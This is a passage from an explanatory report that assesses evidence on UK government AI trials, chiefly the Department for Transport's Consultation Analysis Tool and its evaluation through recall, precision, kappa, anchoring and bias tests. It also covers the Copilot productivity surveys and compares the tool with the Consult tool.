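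Even the 26 minutes may be too high. Participants estimated their own savings, and only 7,115 of the 20,000 answered the survey. The government applied their average to all 20,000 when it announced a saving equivalent to a year's work by 1,130 people. About a fifth of licence holders were not active users, while only 2% of survey respondents had never used the tool. If everyone who didn't respond had saved nothing, the average would fall to about nine minutes. The true figure is probably between nine and 26 minutes.

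*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) covers a smaller trial of 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers. Users recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators also tried to count wasted effort. They treated the time spent on a task as a loss if users didn't use the output or did the task only because they had Copilot.

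Suppose Copilot cut one task from 25 minutes to 10, but a worker spent another 10 minutes on a draft they threw away. Counting only the successful task gives a saving of 15 minutes, but the department's method subtracts the time spent on the discarded draft, leaving a net saving of five minutes.

The evaluators found that Copilot saved a little time on most types of task, especially writing, but scheduling and generating images took longer with it. They found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. This does not prove that there was no effect, because only 32% of licence holders returned usable diaries and productivity was not the evaluation's main focus, as Computing reported in *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

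The department also watched 11 people carry out set tasks. Copilot users made slides more than seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Their data analysis in Excel was slower and less accurate. Such a small test is weak evidence about Copilot in general, but it is a useful warning because data analysis was among the activities with the highest estimated potential.

Results from the Department for Work and Pensions were more favourable. Copilot users scored 0.56 points higher than non-users on job satisfaction (on a seven-point scale) and 0.49 points higher on the perceived quality of their work, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. But the department had not assigned licences at random or surveyed staff before the trial, so the users may already have been more satisfied.

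Time saved on one task can also go into another. Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* reports a 2026 survey of 1,033 UK teachers, in which 51% of those who used AI thought it had eased their workload, but only 35% worked fewer hours. Pupils may still benefit if teachers spend the saved time on better lessons, but that benefit can't be measured by working hours alone.

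Esnaashari and colleagues found a similar gap in the March 2025 survey of public-sector workers in four regions. Among users of AI, 79% thought it had improved their productivity, but only 29% thought it had increased what their employers expected of them. The researchers questioned whether AI had transformed the work. Hashem told Computer Weekly that AI could meaningfully change how public-sector workers spend their time if the government introduced it effectively and staff received enough training and assurance.

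The Copilot trials covered general office work, so they test the 41% estimate better than the estimate of 143 million transactions. To test the transaction estimate, a department would need to time a service from application to decision before and after automation, including the time spent on checks, corrections and appeals.

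## How well did the text-analysis tools Francis helped to build work?

The Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) is the most developed of the text-analysis tools Francis helped to build. In blind tests, it found about 75% of the themes that people had found in the same responses. In live use it found 90%, but the people whose themes it was compared against had started from the tool's own list. CAT can produce a useful first draft of an analysis, but the evidence that it matches expert analysts is much weaker.

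### Recall, precision and the F1 score

All of this work uses the same three measures. Suppose human analysts find 10 themes in a set of responses, and a tool proposes 16, of which 8 match the analysts' themes.

Recall = matches / themes people found = 8/10 = 0.8

Precision = matches / themes the tool proposed = 8/16 = 0.5

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.62

The F1 score is low if either recall or precision is low, so a tool can't score well by proposing hundreds of themes or only the most obvious one. All three measures treat the human answer as correct, which is a problem when people disagree.

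### Sorting text with few labelled examples

Researchers have to label many texts by hand to train a conventional text classifier. *Cheap Learning* (Castro-González, Chung and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of reducing that work. Francis was the fourth of seven authors.

- **Weak supervision** uses rules written by people who know the subject. For example, a news article containing "Canberra" is probably about Australia. Each rule either labels a text or abstains, and a statistical model works out how much weight to give each rule.
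- **Transfer learning** starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, and trains it further on a small labelled set.
- **Prompting** puts a question to a language model, such as "Does this text contain abuse?" In the "zero-shot" version, the model receives no labelled examples.

The researchers tested these methods on spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They used between 16 and 1,024 labelled examples for training. Their main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two categories, which gives the rarer category equal weight. Only about 12% of the Wikipedia comments were attacks, so a classifier that labelled every comment harmless would be right about 88% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.47.

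In most cases a few hundred labelled examples were enough for a macro F1 above 0.7. GPT-4 did better without any, scoring about 0.8 on the realistic mix of Wikipedia comments and above 0.9 on an even mix of film reviews. Classifying 10,000 reviews this way would have cost about £8. The reviews might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers collected 855 newer ones from another website, on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still scored between 0.87 and 0.94.

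Small changes to the wording of a prompt could greatly affect the results, at least with older models. On the newer reviews, GPT-3 scored 0.67, 0.85 and 0.11 with three prompts. A model with a good overall score could also make lopsided errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had fairly similar F1 scores, but GPT-3.5 was much more likely to put too many texts in one category. Castro-González and colleagues concluded that researchers still need labelled data to test a model, even if they no longer need it for training.

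### Finding every point in a set of documents

Both of those tasks had two possible answers, which the researchers knew in advance. Someone analysing a public consultation doesn't know beforehand what points people will make. *MIMDE* (Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to test language models on this harder problem. Francis was the first and corresponding author.

MIMDE stands for Multi-Insight Multi-Document Extraction. A model first lists the distinct points, or insights, in a set of documents, then records which documents contain each one. Insights should be specific. In answers about the voting age, "Anyone that pays taxes should be allowed to vote" is an insight, while "Taxes and vote eligibility" is only a topic.

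The researchers paid about 1,000 people to answer five mock consultation questions, on subjects such as pavement parking and speed limits. They drew up a list of insights for each question. Three other people labelled each response, and an insight counted as present if at least two of them marked it. The researchers also had language models write a synthetic set of responses, telling them which insights to include and what kind of person to imitate. The human dataset cost about £7,800 and the synthetic one about £440.

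They then tested 20 models on both.

| Step | Best recall, human-written responses | Best recall, synthetic responses | Correlation between models' recall on the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the insights | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Assigning them to responses | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Cohere's Command R+ had the best recall on the human-written responses. GPT-4 found fewer insights, with a recall of 0.64, but its precision of 0.85 gave it the best F1 score (0.72).

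Scores for listing insights were typically 0.1 to 0.2 higher on synthetic responses than on human ones. A department that tested a tool only on synthetic text would therefore overestimate its performance, but could still get a fair idea of which models were better. For assigning insights to responses, scores on synthetic text barely predicted scores on human text, so even the ranking of models was unreliable.

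Francis and colleagues suggested that the models writing the synthetic responses may have left out some of the insights they were told to include. If so, the answer key was wrong, and a model could be marked wrong for correctly reporting that a point was absent. Checking the synthetic responses by hand would fix this but reduce the saving.

The low scores for assigning insights partly reflect errors in the first step, because a model can't assign an insight it didn't list. Every model also received the same prompts, which probably lowered some models' scores.

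### What did the public want from AI analysis?

The Department for Transport (DfT) asked the public about AI before it started building CAT. It commissioned the research company Thinks Insight & Strategy to hold workshops with 71 people in London, Newport and Glasgow in summer 2023. The researchers also interviewed 10 people who had contacted government or answered a consultation, and nine people from transport organisations. Bright was one of two outside experts who checked the materials.

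In the Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023), most participants were comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses, but less comfortable with it drafting replies to letters, a task they thought required empathy. Their main concerns about using AI in consultations were accuracy, bias and jobs. They doubted that AI would understand sarcasm, slang or poor English, though some pointed out that people struggle with these too.

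Participants wanted the department to prove that the technology worked, start small, keep people involved and be open about its use. Some suggested comparing AI and human analyses of the same responses. The department later made this comparison, tested for bias and published the results. It kept people in charge of the final list of themes and the written report.

Human review did not reassure some participants, who worried that civil servants would become overconfident in the AI and stop checking it properly. This was also a problem for the evaluation.

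### How does CAT work?

The department runs about 55 consultations a year, some with hundreds of thousands of responses. Staff or contractors traditionally read a sample, agree a list of themes and then record which themes appear in each response. This can take months and more than half of a consultation's budget.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) names seven people as the team behind CAT but does not say who did what. Francis, Esnaashari and Poletaev were from the Turing, and the other four were from the department.

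CAT analyses each consultation question in three steps:

1. **Proposing themes.** Several runs of a language model each read the responses in a different random order and suggest themes. Further runs merge the duplicates. CAT also picks out "golden insights", rare points that could matter for policy.
2. **Human review.** Staff read a random sample of responses and compare them with the proposed themes. They can reword, merge, remove or add themes.
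3. **Assigning themes.** Several model runs decide which of the approved themes each response mentions. CAT records a theme only if a majority agree.

Majority voting helps most when the runs make different mistakes. If each of three runs had a 10% chance of error and the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Runs of similar models often make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

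The department also built a calculator to help staff decide how many responses to read. In its example of a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each mentioned in at least 5% of responses, the calculator's recommended sample is 120. A rough calculation supports this number. The chance that 120 random responses all miss a given 5% theme is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%, so the chance of missing at least one of 15 such themes is about 3%.

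The sample is a much weaker check on rare themes. A theme mentioned in 1% of responses has a 30% chance of not appearing in the sample. If CAT had missed it too, the reviewers could not have noticed.

### Blind tests and live pilots

The department tested CAT in two ways. One was blind testing, in which people and CAT separately analysed the same set of about 9,100 responses to 11 questions. Three questions came from a real call for ideas on transport strategy and eight from surveys by the Turing. Five of those eight appear to be the MIMDE questions.

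In the live pilots, staff reviewed and corrected CAT's output, and the evaluators compared the original with the corrected version. The pilots covered 32 questions and 198,000 responses on subjects including driving test bookings and net zero ports. Researchers checked the themes assigned to only 720 of these responses.

| Test | Recall, finding themes | Precision, finding themes | F1, assigning themes |
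|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Live | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

In the blind tests, CAT found 124 of the 165 human themes. Half of the themes it proposed had no human match. Some of these may have been real themes that people had missed or thought unimportant, and others may have been invented. The evaluators couldn't tell which, because they matched the two lists with a language model, which was imperfect, with a macro F1 of 0.8 against human judgements.

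The blind score for assigning themes does not include errors from the first step, because the evaluators gave CAT the human list of themes. CAT tended to assign too many themes, with a recall of 0.90 but a precision of 0.71.

The live figures are probably too high because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose a set of responses contains 15 themes and CAT finds 12. If a reviewer notices only one of the three missing themes, the "correct" list has 13 themes, and CAT's measured recall is 12/13, or 92%, while its true recall is 12/15, or 80%.

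The transport strategy exercise gives the closest comparison, because it was in both tests. When people worked separately on three of its questions, about 60% of CAT's themes matched theirs. In a pilot of 19 questions, where staff saw CAT's themes first, they kept 89% without substantial changes. They may have recognised good themes they would otherwise have missed, but they may also have accepted doubtful ones.

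Some of the gap between the two tests has other causes. The department improved CAT between pilots, and the live reviewers knew the policy area. The scoring was also strict, because a changed title counted as an error even if the description stayed the same. A better test of the reviewers would be to add a few false themes to CAT's list, remove a few real ones, and count how many changes they catch.

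It is also unclear whether the LLM-only design was the most accurate. In early tests, a version that grouped similar points with a standard clustering method scored an F1 of 0.77 for finding themes, compared with 0.59 for CAT in the blind tests. The two scores may come from different data. The department preferred the LLM-only design because its recall was more consistent and it could improve as new models came out.

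### Do human analysts agree with each other?

A perfect score would be unrealistic, because people also disagree about themes. In the MIMDE data, all three annotators chose exactly the same set of insights for only 23% of responses.

The department compared CAT's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Across 10 questions, both rates were about 92%. This sounds high, but most themes are absent from most responses, so two people will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

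κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each assigned a theme to a random 10% of responses, they would agree 82% of the time. Agreement of 92% would then give a kappa of 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. The department used a version of kappa for three annotators on most questions. Overall, kappa was 0.56 between CAT and people, and 0.52 among people.

The Department for Transport concluded that CAT performed comparably to human experts. But on eight of the 10 questions, CAT was compared with annotators recruited online, who often disagreed. The other two used professional researchers, with 50 responses per question. On one, CAT's kappa was 0.92, against 0.75 between researchers, but that test was a live pilot, so it was open to anchoring. The other test was blind, and CAT's kappa was 0.60, against 0.77 between researchers. One question is not enough to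 show that CAT is worse than experts, but the evidence that it is equally good comes mainly from comparisons with non-experts.

CAT's percentages also need careful interpretation, because the range it gives for how common each theme is doesn't account for themes assigned wrongly. CAT calculates this range by repeatedly resampling the responses. A theme found in 10% of 25,600 responses would have a range of about 9.6% to 10.4%, even if CAT had assigned it far too often.

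The developers had hoped to flag doubtful cases using the probabilities the model gave its answers, but these were close to 100% even when reviewers thought the answer was wrong. The department advises describing themes in broad terms, such as "a dominant view", partly because people who answer consultations aren't representative of the public.

### Was CAT less accurate for some groups?

CAT does not receive respondents' demographic details, but it could still do worse on some groups if they write differently. To test this, the evaluators used three of the Turing's questions, each answered by 1,204 people who had given their age, gender, ethnicity, education, disability status and main language. They calculated an F1 score for every response and used regression to see whether any of these characteristics predicted it.

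Together the characteristics explained almost none of the variation. Scores were about 0.03 higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for White respondents, but the pattern was not consistent across questions or measures. Scores were 0.01 lower for people whose main language wasn't English. The standard error was 0.02, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.05 lower to 0.03 higher.

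This is good evidence against a large bias among the people tested, but they were not the people most at risk of it. All had joined through Prolific, which suggests reasonable written English and confidence with computers. Only 11 were aged 70 or over, and seven had no formal qualifications. The test also covered only the assignment of themes. If CAT had overlooked a concern raised mainly by one group when it first listed the themes, the test would not have detected it.

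### How much could CAT save?

The department estimates that CAT saves 50–70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as about 15,000 responses and a million words. Using the tool for all its consultations could save the department £1.5–4 million a year. These are rough estimates, based partly on what researchers said about how long manual analysis takes.

The annual figure assumes that a medium-sized consultation costs £80,000–100,000. For 55 of them, a saving of 50–70% would be:

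55 × £80,000 × 0.5 = £2.2 million

55 × £100,000 × 0.7 ≈ £3.9 million

Many consultations are much smaller. The one on net zero ports averaged 34 responses per question, and staff read all of them anyway. The lower end of the department's range may therefore be more realistic.

The department also estimates that CAT has saved £500,000 and 15,000 hours of work. It compared the tool's cost with that of people carefully analysing every response. As the evaluation acknowledges, analysts sometimes read only a sample of the responses to a very large consultation. CAT would then save less money, and part of its benefit would be a more complete analysis.

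Faster analysis may not speed up decisions. Some of the transport organisations interviewed in 2023 thought that delays came mostly from ministers deciding how to respond.

Concerns about job losses remain largely unanswered. Workshop participants suspected that "efficiency" meant redundancies, and many wanted the department to move affected staff to other roles. The evaluation presents the 15,000 hours as time for other work but includes no staffing figures. Keeping people in the review preserves some of the work, but reviewing each question takes one to five hours, much less than the manual task it replaces.

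### How does CAT compare with Consult?

The Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI products, has developed a similar tool called Consult. It also proposes themes and, once policy staff have approved them, assigns them to responses. The code is open source.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. In the main test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult scored an F1 of 0.816 against a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Reviewers left 73% of Consult's answers unchanged. In the rest, they added themes about three times as often as they removed them.

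The evaluators concluded that Consult agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with each other. The design made this likely, because every reviewer started with Consult's answer. Consult differed from a reviewer only where that reviewer had changed something, whereas two reviewers could differ wherever either had made a change. Half of the responses took 19 seconds or less to review, so anchoring is a concern here as well.

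A separate test on responses from a third-party campaign gave much less stable results. Consult scored about 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers in the first phase, then 0.86 against a single reviewer in the second. Changes to the themes between phases may explain some of the increase, but the reviewers may also have applied different standards.

CAT's live score of 0.93 is not evidence that it is better than Consult, because the two tools were tested on different questions and themes, with different reviewers. A fair comparison would run both on the same responses and score their results against those of analysts who had seen neither tool's output.
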